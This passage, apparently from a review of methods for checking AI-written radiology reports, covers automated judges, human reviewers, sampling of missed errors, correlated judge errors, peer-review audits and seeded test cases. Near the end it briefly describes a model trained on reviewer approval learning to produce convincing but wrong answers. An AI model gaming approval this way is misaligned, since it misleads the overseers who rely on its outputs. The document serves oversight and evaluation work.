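A judge can use the image and still have a low VGS, because it may read the original image correctly but fail to register the edit. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every inserted error but never changed its verdict after an edit, giving it a GEDR of 1 and a VGS of 0. It could hardly have detected all the errors without using the image. The edits did change its scores, but not enough to cross the cutoff between accepting and rejecting, which partly explains the VGS of 0.

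Khanbayov and Kurban show that the two measures can be combined to estimate how often this happens. If each verdict depends on whether the judge's reading of one visual detail matches the explanation, then the share of details it reads correctly in the original, minus the share it reads correctly after the edit, is

GEDR − VGS − share of verdicts that change after re-saving.

On the two larger datasets, the median difference was 31 percentage points. The typical judge followed only about 54% of the edits to details it could otherwise read. By the researchers' count, rejecting every judge with a VGS below 0.20 would have been wrong in at least six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, because the GEDR in those cases was above 0.5.

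That cutoff of 0.5 may be too generous. When the researchers ran five of the judges without images, the highest detection rate on any dataset was 0.64, although chance could explain it. Several of the averages in the table are no higher than this, so they alone are weak evidence of grounding. People checked a sample of the edits on the two larger datasets and found every edit in the sample valid. A judge that fails to follow such edits may miss similar details in ordinary images, so a low VGS deserves investigation even when the GEDR is high.

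Neither measure shows that a judge will choose the right answer. When the judges had to choose the best of several answers about charts, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 picked a visually wrong one 11% of the time, despite its low scores in the table. VisualPRM-8B did so 42% of the time. Blanking the image is a poor substitute for these tests. The four commercial judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but only 57% when it was replaced with the wrong image, so they seem to respond partly to whether there is an image.

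A hospital could run the second test on X-rays by inserting an error into a report whose findings a CT scan has confirmed. It should also run the judge without the X-ray, to check that the wording doesn't reveal the error. Editing an X-ray convincingly is harder, but the hospital could swap it for another patient's, as Lotfinia and colleagues did when testing models as readers. Schwartz and colleagues also swapped X-rays to test RadRef. With the right X-rays, RadRef's agreement with radiologists was 4.1 standard deviations above its average across 20 random swaps, which is good evidence that its scores depend on the image.

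### What agreement with radiologists proves

Researchers usually validate an automated judge by comparing it with people, who also disagree with one another. The six radiologists in GREEN's validation differed from one another by an average of 0.83 significant errors per report, and GREEN differed from them by an average of 1.02. GREEN was closer to one radiologist than any of the other five were, and further from another than any of the other five were, so whether it looks like a typical member of the panel depends on which radiologist it is compared with.

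*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which used an automated judge to score people's work on tasks such as inventing acronyms, describes agreement between people as the practical ceiling for a judge. This is reasonable for matters of taste, but it can be wrong when a question has a right answer. If two radiologists each read 80% of yes-or-no findings correctly and their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time. The table shows how often three possible judges would agree with one of the radiologists.

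| Judge | Accuracy | Agreement with the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 80% |
| As accurate as the radiologist, with independent errors | 80% | 68% |
| As accurate as the radiologist, with an error correlation of 0.5 | 80% | 84% |

An automated judge that made no mistakes would agree with a radiologist more often than another radiologist does. A judge that made the same mistakes as the radiologist would agree even more often, just as a model can score higher by sharing the errors in a reference standard.

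In the RadRef study, two radiologists counted the errors in 100 AI-written reports. When ranking reports by their false findings, CRIMSON agreed with each radiologist about 76% of the time. The radiologists' counts agreed with each other only 71% or 58% of the time, depending on whose ranking was the target. CRIMSON may have been more consistent than either radiologist, but some of its advantage comes from the scoring, which gave only half credit for ties. The radiologists' counts often tied because they were whole numbers.

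For omissions, RadRef's tau with the radiologists was 0.295 (95% confidence interval 0.10–0.47), compared with 0.386 (0.20–0.55) between the radiologists. These intervals are too wide to show whether RadRef is worse than a second radiologist at this task or about as good.

High overall agreement can also hide a failure on the cases that matter most. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a judge decided whether each of 100 answers came from an image, from its caption or from neither. It agreed with people on 88 of them, with a kappa of about 0.78. But it recognised only two of the 13 answers that people had labelled "neither", so it would have been of little use for finding answers with no basis in either source.

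*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings if people interpret the instructions differently. For example, if two radiologists who define an enlarged heart differently had to settle on one score for an AI report, an automated judge's measured agreement with that score would depend on whose definition prevailed.

An automated judge's agreement with radiologists is most informative on images where the radiologists agree with one another and a biopsy or scan supports them. When radiologists disagree about an image, the judge's agreement with some of them shows only that it tends to side with those radiologists. Using their labels to correct the judge's estimated error rate would bring the estimate closer to their opinion, but not necessarily to the truth.

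## Combining automated judges with human reviewers

An automated judge can screen every report an AI model writes, but its verdicts alone don't show how many errors it missed. Radiologists can find some of the missed errors, but they have time to check only a fraction of the reports. A hospital can use both, as long as the judge doesn't influence the radiologists checking it.

### Four steps for checking AI-written reports

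Suppose a model drafts chest X-ray reports. Reviewers check every draft that the judge flags and a random sample of the rest, in one mixed list, so that they can't tell which drafts it flagged. The work has four steps:

1. The reviewer looks at the X-ray and records a reading, including any doubts, before seeing the draft or the judge's verdict.
2. The judge screens every draft, including those that no reviewer will check. It can run at any time, provided reviewers don't see the results.
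3. If the reviewer and the judge disagree about whether the draft contains an error, a further reviewer reads the case independently.
4. If the reviewers still disagree and no other test can settle the matter, the hospital records the case as contested and keeps every reading.

The case for having reviewers record their own reading before seeing the automated judge's is inferred from radiology and from experiments on other tasks. In English breast screening, second readers agreed with fewer doubtful recalls when they couldn't see the first reader's decision. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a quantity after seeing background information and a suggested number. Their estimates moved 51% of the way from the suggested number to the true value when they saw the number before the information, and 68% when they saw it after.

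Seeing an AI answer also seems to suppress doubt. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films and let them decline to answer. In one experiment, people declined 44% of the time without AI advice and 3% when they could ask for it, even though all the advice was wrong. The participants were members of the public answering trivia questions, but a reviewer who saw the draft first might also record fewer cases as doubtful.

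Reviewers who record a reading before seeing the AI's answer can still be influenced by it in their final decision. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved about halfway from their own estimates towards the AI's, whether or not this made them more accurate. The hospital should therefore keep the first reading and use it to evaluate the automated judge. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the same sequence of first answer, advice and final answer to measure how much people rely on AI.

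Direct evidence supports automated screening for errors that are visible in the text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, ran a language model on 95,582 reports from a Chinese hospital, 4.6% of which contained an error. It detected 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were correct. But these were errors such as "left" for "right", or a conclusion that contradicted the description. Neither the model nor the radiologists who set the reference answers had access to the images, so the result doesn't show whether the model can detect overlooked nodules. The evidence that automated judges can do that is much weaker.

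The idea of sending disagreements to a further reviewer is extrapolated from arbitration in breast screening, where the two readers do the same job. That reviewer's workload could be small or large. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that radiologists and an AI system disagreed on about 3.3% of scans for blood clots in the lung. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), an AI checker flagged 14.1% of 638 reports, with rates for individual radiologists ranging from 4.8% to 27.5%.

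The benefit of recording contested cases is also an inference. When researchers kept every expert's opinion in a test set, the top-ranked models changed, but it doesn't follow that keeping the same record makes routine checking safer.

### Estimating what the judge missed

Suppose the model writes 10,000 reports and the judge flags 1,200. Reviewers confirm an error in 700 of these, so 58% of the flags are right. They also check 400 of the 8,800 unflagged reports at random and find an error in 12, or 3%. If that rate holds for all the unflagged reports, the judge missed

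8,800 × 12 / 400 = 264

reports with errors. It caught 700 out of an estimated 964, so its sensitivity is about 73%.

This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only twelve errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among unflagged reports is about 1.6% to 5.2%, which means 140 to 460 missed errors and a sensitivity between 61% and 84%. If the reviewers checked 1,600 unflagged reports and found 48 errors, the interval for sensitivity would narrow to 67% to 78%.

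Without the sample, the hospital would have no estimate of missed errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested an automated judge on AI agents that carry out transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Reviewers might miss more errors if they read the unflagged sample as a separate batch, because only 3% of those reports contain an error, compared with about 45% of the 1,600 reports on the mixed list. If they could see the judge's verdicts, they might confirm more of its flags and find fewer errors in the sample. If they confirmed 750 flags and found only eight errors among the 400 unflagged reports, the estimated sensitivity would rise to 81% with no change in the judge. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own study, where the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. The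 researchers looked for signs of bias, but their check had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect.

### When reviewers disagree about what counts as an error

Reviewers agree well about some kinds of error and poorly about others. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach* reports a kappa of 0.998 for confusions of left and right. At the main hospital Wang and colleagues studied, kappa was 0.78 for whether a report contained any error in its text. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* reports kappas from 0.02 to 0.66 between pairs of radiologists.

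To see how this affects the estimate, suppose two reviewers each mark 700 of the flagged reports and 12 of the sample as erroneous, but not all the same ones. If each marks a share *p* of the reports, the share that both mark is

*p* − (1 − κ) × *p*(1 − *p*),

and the share that at least one marks is the same expression with a plus sign. The table applies this to two levels of agreement.

| Kappa | A report counts as erroneous if | Errors among flagged reports | Errors in the sample of 400 | Estimated missed errors | Judge's sensitivity |
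|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | both reviewers say so | 636 | 9 | 198 | 76% |
| 0.78 | either reviewer says so | 764 | 15 | 330 | 70% |
| 0.30 | both reviewers say so | 496 | 4 | 88 | 85% |
| 0.30 | either reviewer says so | 904 | 20 | 440 | 67% |

With a kappa of 0.78, the choice of rule matters less than the sample size. With a kappa of 0.30, the choice changes sensitivity by 18 points and more than doubles the estimated number of erroneous reports, from 584 to 1,344. Sensitivity changes less than this count because a looser definition of error adds both errors the judge caught and errors it missed. The table assumes that reviewers agree equally well in both groups, but they may agree less about errors the judge missed, which are probably subtler.

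Each report in the sample represents 22 unflagged ones, so changing one decision there moves the estimate of missed errors by 22, while changing a decision about a flagged report moves the count by one. A hospital with limited time for second opinions should get them on the sample first. They should cover reports the first reviewer passed as well as those marked as erroneous, because a second reviewer who sees only the latter can remove errors from the count but not add them. The second annotator in the laterality study re-read both kinds, covering 100 of the 120 reports with errors and 400 of the 9,880 without.

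A supervisor might hope to measure the judge once and then rely on its flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction:

true error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the judge flagged 500 of about 9,036 sound reports, so its specificity is 94.5%. If it flags 15% of next month's reports, the corrected error rate is about 14%. If it flags fewer than 5.5%, the correction gives an impossible negative rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a weak judge. The correction also assumes that the judge's accuracy stays the same, but a new version of the drafting model may make errors that are harder for the judge to detect. Checking a fresh sample from every batch is safer.

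### Why more judges may add little

Adding automated judges, like adding second readers, helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

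If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they provide about as much independent evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

fully independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

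This figure measures independence, not accuracy. The three strong judges averaged 92% accuracy, and their majority vote was 93% accurate. A mixed group of six strong and five weaker judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 91.5%. A supervisor choosing judges should therefore consider both independence and accuracy.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. A third of the items came from those that people disagreed about most, so some of the shared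 errors may have been defensible minority opinions.

Some model errors overlap less. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested whether medical vision-language models changed their answers when researchers reworded a question. Different models tended to change their answers on different questions, with an average correlation of only 0.07. Voting could plausibly reduce this instability, but it would not correct a mistake that the models share.

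Shared errors also bias a judge towards models like itself. A judge tends to accept a drafting model's mistake if it would make the same one, and when it is wrong about a case, it will mark a correct answer as an error. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated that of stronger ones.

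*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared nine automated judges' scores for 39 models. One Qwen judge scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Even after the researchers accounted for accuracy, all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

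A hospital should therefore avoid using a judge from the same family as the model that drafts its reports. Choosing a judge from another company is not enough, since Hossain and colleagues found that strong judges from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another. A human reviewer may add more than a second AI model would. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.60 between two AI models and 0.41 between people and models.

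### Disagreement as a signal for human review

Disagreement between AI and people could point reviewers to contested cases. In *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction* (Rasromani, Kang and colleagues, 2025), two language models and three radiologists assigned risk categories to 100 reports on pancreatic cysts. AI and radiologists differed in eight cases, and the radiologists also differed from one another in seven of these.

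This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. When three radiologists don't all choose the same category, a model's answer must differ from at least one of theirs. If the researchers counted any such difference as a disagreement, even a model that guessed would have disagreed in all seven of those cases. The models differed from the radiologists in only one of the 93 cases where the radiologists were unanimous, which is more informative. But the radiologists had seen the model's category before giving their own, which may have increased agreement, and both the radiologists and the models worked from report text, not images.

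In the eighth case, the report contained the words "There is enhancing mural nodules", probably with "no" missing before "enhancing". All three radiologists chose a different category from both models, and the models may have taken the sentence literally. One model had learned the task from answers written by the other, GPT-4o, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

Two models can also agree because neither can detect a finding. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* found that HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" to every question about pneumothorax, so they always agreed and missed all 432 cases. Lingshu detected 67% of those cases, so comparing either model with Lingshu would have revealed most of the misses.

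*A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) shows how often two models can make the same error. Two small models extracted 3,600 items from 400 reports. Both were right on 64% of the items and gave the same wrong answer on 14%. A person reviewing every disagreement would have checked 22% of the items, but 18% of the answers the models agreed on would still have been wrong.

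The signal also varies by finding. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how often radiologists and three AI models disagreed about chest X-rays.

| Finding | Between radiologists | Between AI and radiologists | Between AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 31.8% | 32.3% | 33.8% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.6% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| Atelectasis | 30.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |
| No abnormality | 26.4% | 44.1% | 24.4% |

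The overall rates are almost equal, but the models agreed with one another about which X-rays were normal far more often than they agreed with radiologists. A system that asked for human review only when AI models disagreed would flag many atelectasis cases and miss many disputes about whether an X-ray was normal. The radiologists and the models read different sets of X-rays, so differences between the images may explain part of these gaps.

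Sharma and colleagues also trained a model to predict disagreement between radiologists from the image. Its average prediction was close to the actual rate (36.0% against 31.8%), but it predicted the most disagreement about whether an X-ray was normal, the question on which radiologists disagreed least. The close average therefore doesn't show that the model can identify the cases radiologists will dispute.

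### Sending cases to people by confidence

A hospital could instead accept the judge's confident verdicts and send the rest to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where an AI rater and people checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

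They then gave people different kinds of AI help with the uncertain sentences. Showing the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right, without lowering it when the AI was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

Practice probably explains part of that last gain, because many people took part in successive rounds. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% even though the human raters had no AI help. By then, showing them evidence alone no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's verdict and confidence reduced it.

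Shi and colleagues had less success across eight sets of questions on topics such as deception by AI models and unsafe plans. People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. A perfect system for choosing between them would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination with hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using people or Claude alone, whichever was better.

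Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in the earlier study. Jain and colleagues estimated the AI's confidence from 50 attempts at each sentence, and it tracked accuracy fairly well. In the later study, Sonnet's stated confidence had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.73, on tasks the researchers chose because they were hard for AI. Confidence routing therefore seems worth trying when a hospital has shown on its own cases that low confidence identifies the judge's mistakes.

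AI help also made people's errors more like the AI's. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% when choosing from a list of its suggested answers. Their overall accuracy barely changed because they did better on the questions Sonnet got right. The researchers did not assign the types of help at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, the pattern fits the calculation by Agarwal and colleagues, which mostly had radiologists and AI work separately. A hospital that adds AI help for reviewers should measure how many of the judge's errors the reviewers still correct, as well as their overall accuracy.

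### Where the analogy with radiology fails

Radiologists can settle some disputes with a biopsy, a better scan or a later diagnosis, but there may be no such test for a business decision. In *EuroExec* (2026), which covers executive decisions, an AI judge's scores correlated more strongly with people's scores than people's scores correlated with each other. The judge exaggerated the gap between the best and worst answers, which raised the correlation, and it did not reproduce the range of human opinion. In a field without such a test, the 73% in the worked example would measure the share of reviewers' objections that the judge anticipated, and nobody could tell how many of those objections were right.

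Automated judges need to be tested for accuracy as well as consistency. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters. Good reference answers can also be hard to find. Shi and colleagues considered more than 40 datasets and used eight, partly because many lacked reliable answers.

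Radiology also has readers with years of specialist training, while both routing studies used paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. In Jain and colleagues' study, participants' average unaided accuracy rose from 75% to 83% between the first and last rounds. If reviewers are still learning, a change in the judge's measured sensitivity may come from the reviewers rather than the judge. To tell which has changed, a supervisor would need to give the reviewers some of the same cases again.

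A shared vocabulary makes it easier to tell whether two radiologists agree. Agreement was almost perfect on "left" and "right", which are about as clear as categories can be. Reviewers of open-ended advice may object to different sentences for different reasons, so a supervisor would first have to define what counts as an error. Otherwise, the supervisor will learn little about the model from the reviewers' disagreements.

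A model trained on reviewers' approval can learn to write answers that look right to them, and Shi and colleagues warn that human feedback may reward incorrect or unsafe behaviour if AI help leads reviewers to repeat a model's errors. Radiology's record of disagreement comes mostly from images that nobody had adjusted to win the reader's approval, so it may understate how often reviewers of AI-written text will accept a convincing mistake.

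## Auditing the people, the model and the judge

A hospital has to audit its reviewers as well as the model to find out how often reviewers accept a convincing mistake. Radiology departments have audited their own staff for decades, and the methods that take the least effort find very few errors.

### Scoring a colleague's report

The American College of Radiology's *RADPEER*, which dates from 2002, is the leading system of peer review among American radiologists. A radiologist reading a new scan often looks at the patient's previous one and forms an opinion of the earlier report. In RADPEER, the radiologist records that opinion as a score. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* describes the scale adopted in 2016: 1 means agreement, 2 an understandable miss, and 3 a mistake the first radiologist should have avoided.

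Reviews of this kind rarely record a serious error. In *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program*, radiologists reported a clinically significant discrepancy in 0.42% of 29,044 reviewed cases. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* describes a department where nearly 1,700 random reviews found 44 minor discrepancies and no significant ones. The rate was much higher in *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013), where an outside panel of academic radiologists found significant errors in 3.5% of more than 12,600 readings by 42 radiologists.

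Part of this eightfold gap may come from differences in definitions and patients, but some radiologists also suspect under-reporting. *Forty-One Million RADPEER Reviews Later* (Chaudhry, Del Gaizo and colleagues, 2020) surveyed more than 300 practices. Radiology Business reports that 31% of respondents said their practice under-reported significant discrepancies, while 44% said it did not. The reasons they gave for under-reporting included fear of retribution, too little anonymity and the time needed to document a disagreement.

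Changing the review procedure seems to help radiologists find more discrepancies. Radiology Business' *Integrating peer review into PACS helps boost radiologists’ ability to find discrepancies* describes a study by Yacoub and colleagues. In it, 24 radiologists used a tool that chose cases at random, hid the first radiologist's name and worked inside the image viewer. The average rate of significant discrepancies they reported rose from 0.19% to 0.93%, while 14 colleagues who kept using RADPEER reported none. Rates varied widely between radiologists, and the tool introduced all three changes at once, so the study can't show which one mattered.

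The scores are also unreliable. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 specialists scored the same 25 discrepancies, and their agreement was slight to fair. If a department investigates only the cases with the worst scores, which cases it investigates will depend heavily on who scored them.

### What other audits can detect

Other methods rely less on a colleague's willingness to report a mistake, but each has its own blind spot.

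| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review by score | Obvious errors in everyday reports | Errors that colleagues overlook or prefer not to report |
| Blinded re-reading | Differences between readers, including subtle ones | Errors that both readers make |
| Standard test set | Readers who do worse than others on the same cases | Lapses that happen only in routine work |
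| Review of interval cancers | Visible cancers that readers passed as normal | False alarms, and cancers not yet diagnosed |
| Feedback from tissue results | False alarms and wrong diagnoses in patients who had a biopsy | Disease in patients who did not have one |
| Seeded cases | Lapses in routine work | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |

English breast screening readers take PERFORMS, a standard test made up of difficult mammograms with known outcomes. Everyone reads the same cases, so readers can be compared fairly. But a good result doesn't guarantee good routine work. Evans and colleagues found that the radiologists they tested missed far more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

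Federal rules require each American mammography facility to follow up positive readings and compare them with the pathology results. This feedback corrects radiologists who recall too many women, but it leaves out missed cancers because those women have no biopsy to compare. Reviews of interval cancers identify some of these misses.

Anyone who reviews an interval cancer knows that the woman had cancer, so hindsight can inflate the number of misses, as it did in the 1993 study that Brady cites. The pancreatic cancer study guarded against this by having reviewers first re-read earlier scans of cancer patients and comparison patients without knowing which were which. One reviewer then received the original report and the tumour's location, scored the miss and looked for its cause. A hospital auditing an AI-written report could do the same, since a reviewer who knows that a draft missed a nodule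 will probably find the nodule easy to see.

### When the reviewer is also wrong

Peer review normally counts every disagreement as the first radiologist's mistake, although the reviewer may be the one who is wrong. *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* (2023) sets out the mathematics of a correction, published as part of a full study in 2024. Suppose a disease has three grades of severity, 0, 1 and 2. If the radiologist chose grade *o* and the reviewer chose grade *r*, the probability that the true grade is *s* is proportional to

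*P*(*s*) × *P*(*o* | *s*) × *P*(*r* | *s*).

The first term is how common the grade is. The others are how often the radiologist and the reviewer give those answers when the true grade is *s*.

In the paper's example, 50% of scans are grade 0, 30% grade 1 and 20% grade 2. The reviewer is somewhat more accurate than the radiologist. Suppose the radiologist says grade 0 and the reviewer says grade 1.

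| True grade | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (radiologist right) | 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.075 = 0.032 | 41% |
| 1 (reviewer right) | 0.3 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.042 | 54% |
| 2 (both wrong) | 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.004 | 5% |

With these figures, the reviewer would disagree with the radiologist on about 366 of every 1,000 scans, and ordinary peer review would count all of these as the radiologist's errors. The radiologist would have been wrong in 231 of them and right in the other 135. The radiologist would also have made 34 errors that peer review missed because the reviewer made the same mistake, bringing the actual total to 265.

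The department can estimate reviewers' error rates without knowing anyone's accuracy beforehand. It has several reviewers read the same set of scans independently and estimates the rates from the pattern of agreement, much as the Dawid–Skene method does. It can then use those rates to correct the results from the larger number of scans that only one person reviews.

Like Dawid–Skene, the correction assumes independent errors, so the estimated error rate will be too low if the reviewers share the radiologist's mistakes. It also assumes that a true grade exists, which is doubtful when readers define the grades differently.

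### Planting cases with known answers

Airport X-ray screeners seldom see a real weapon, so airports use seeded cases. Threat image projection software inserts a stored picture of a prohibited item into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more common, gives screeners regular feedback and measures their performance on the job.

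The main difficulty is making the inserted images realistic. Screeners recognise some of them as artificial, and in interviews they said some items were placed where no terrorist would put them because they would be too easy to find. The researchers then had screeners rate 600 such images for both problems. A screener who learns to recognise the editing could score well on the inserted weapons and still miss real ones.

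Radiology has much less experience with seeding. Evans and colleagues avoided the problem of editing images by using complete mammograms from real patients, but they aimed to measure misses, not to improve detection. A hospital should keep seeded cases rare, because fake targets led to many more false alarms in the simulated screening experiment.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its reviewers still catch a model's errors when only 1% of drafts contain one. It collects archived X-rays that the model misread and whose findings a CT scan has confirmed. Each month it places 20 of these among the 4,000 drafts that reviewers check, along with some archived cases whose drafts are correct. The correct drafts keep reviewers from assuming that every archived case contains an error, and they reveal false alarms. Software removes each archived case's report after the reviewer signs it, so it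 never enters a patient's record.

The automated judge screens the same drafts, and reviewers don't see its verdicts. After six months, the results for the 120 planted errors might look like this:

| | Judge flagged the error | Judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer caught the error | 78 | 12 |
| Reviewer missed it | 12 | 18 |

The reviewers caught 90 of the 120 errors, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 82%. The judge also caught 90. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss the same seven or eight errors, but they both missed the same 18, or 15% of the total. Separate audits would not have shown this overlap.

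The hospital could also give the reviewers a separate batch in which half the drafts contain an error. If they caught 90% of the errors in that batch and 75% in routine work, the low-prevalence effect would be one likely reason. The hospital could use planted errors to find out what the judge misses, and a grounding test to check whether its verdicts depend on the image.

### How many clean cases are enough

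If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen drafts and finds no error, the true error rate could still be about 1%. The chance of finding no errors in *n* drafts, when a share *p* of all drafts contain one, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives an upper limit of approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*.

If the reviewer checks 300 drafts and finds no errors, the limit is 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 drafts without an error. A single error among 300 drafts would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

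The rule assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only 75%, as in the seeded test, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.3% after 300 clean drafts. The hospital therefore needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch before it can interpret a clean audit.

The 300 cases must also include enough examples of the finding being tested. If 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, a random sample of 300 contains about six. A model that detected all six could still miss as many as 39% of pneumothoraces in the long run. To test for missed pneumothorax, the hospital should sample X-rays that show one. It should also start a new count after each software update, because results from the old version may not apply to the new one.

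### What to keep on file

Some disputes in breast screening can be settled only at the woman's next visit, so a hospital has to keep its audit records at least until then. The table lists what it would need to keep for each AI-written report.

| Record | Dispute it could help settle |
|---|---|
| The image, with any earlier images the reader saw | Whether the finding was visible |
| The model's version, settings and original draft | Whether the mistake came from the model or from later editing |
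| Each person's independent reading | Whether qualified readers disagreed at the time |
| The judge's version and verdict | Whether the judge missed the error or a person dismissed its warning |
| Every override, with the person's reason | Whether people tend to overrule the model rightly |
| The eventual outcome | Who was right, if a later test can show it |

The record should include the time of each entry and what the reader could see at that point. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell whether two people agreed independently or one followed the other.

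American guidance covers only part of this. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, approved in 2026, advises practices to document each model's version, deployment date, local test results and monitoring data, and says they "may" track how often users override a model. Its list of key documents does not include individual readings or patients' outcomes. It also advises against permanently storing AI outputs unless a radiologist has incorporated them into the normal reporting process. This is a reasonable way to keep unchecked claims out of a patient's record, but a hospital that applied the same rule to its audit log might lose the outputs its radiologists rejected.

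### Monitoring AI in use

Few hospitals can have a radiologist recheck every AI result, so current monitoring relies on reports that radiologists have already written. The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* describes Assess-AI, a registry that uses language models to extract findings from these reports and then compares those findings with the AI's results. The registry covers uses such as detecting pneumothorax and bleeding in the brain, and lets a hospital compare its figures with national ones.

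Comparing the AI's results with radiologists' reports can reveal a sudden change in the model's behaviour, but agreement with the report is a weak measure of accuracy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have bleeding in the brain. The AI flags 80 of them, and radiologists report those 80 and ten more. Nobody detects the other ten, so the registry would record the AI's sensitivity as 89% (80 out of 90), when it is really 80%. If the radiologists saw the AI's result before writing their reports, they would be more likely to miss the same cases.

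The extraction step also adds errors. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used nine language models to search reports on 29,766 head CT scans for mentions of bleeding, to assess an AI triage tool. The best two models had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.78. A hospital relying on such labels could mistake an extraction error for a failure of the imaging AI.

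In an interview with Hall (2026, *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*), Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, recommends that radiologists check a sample of both the agreements and the disagreements. Only the agreements could reveal shared misses, which is also why a hospital has to sample the reports its judge did not flag. But shared misses may be very rare. In the example above, a random sample of 300 agreements would have only about a one in four chance of including any of the ten missed bleeds.

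The College also plans to inspect how hospitals manage AI. Its existing recognition programme, ARCH-AI, relies on facilities' own attestations, according to AHRA's *ARCH-AI and Assess-AI*. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that a new accreditation programme, announced on December 1, will begin with ten pilot sites in early 2027. It will assess areas including local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. Accreditation could make monitoring more common, but even a hospital that monitors diligently could still be measuring only agreement.

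### Loss of skill

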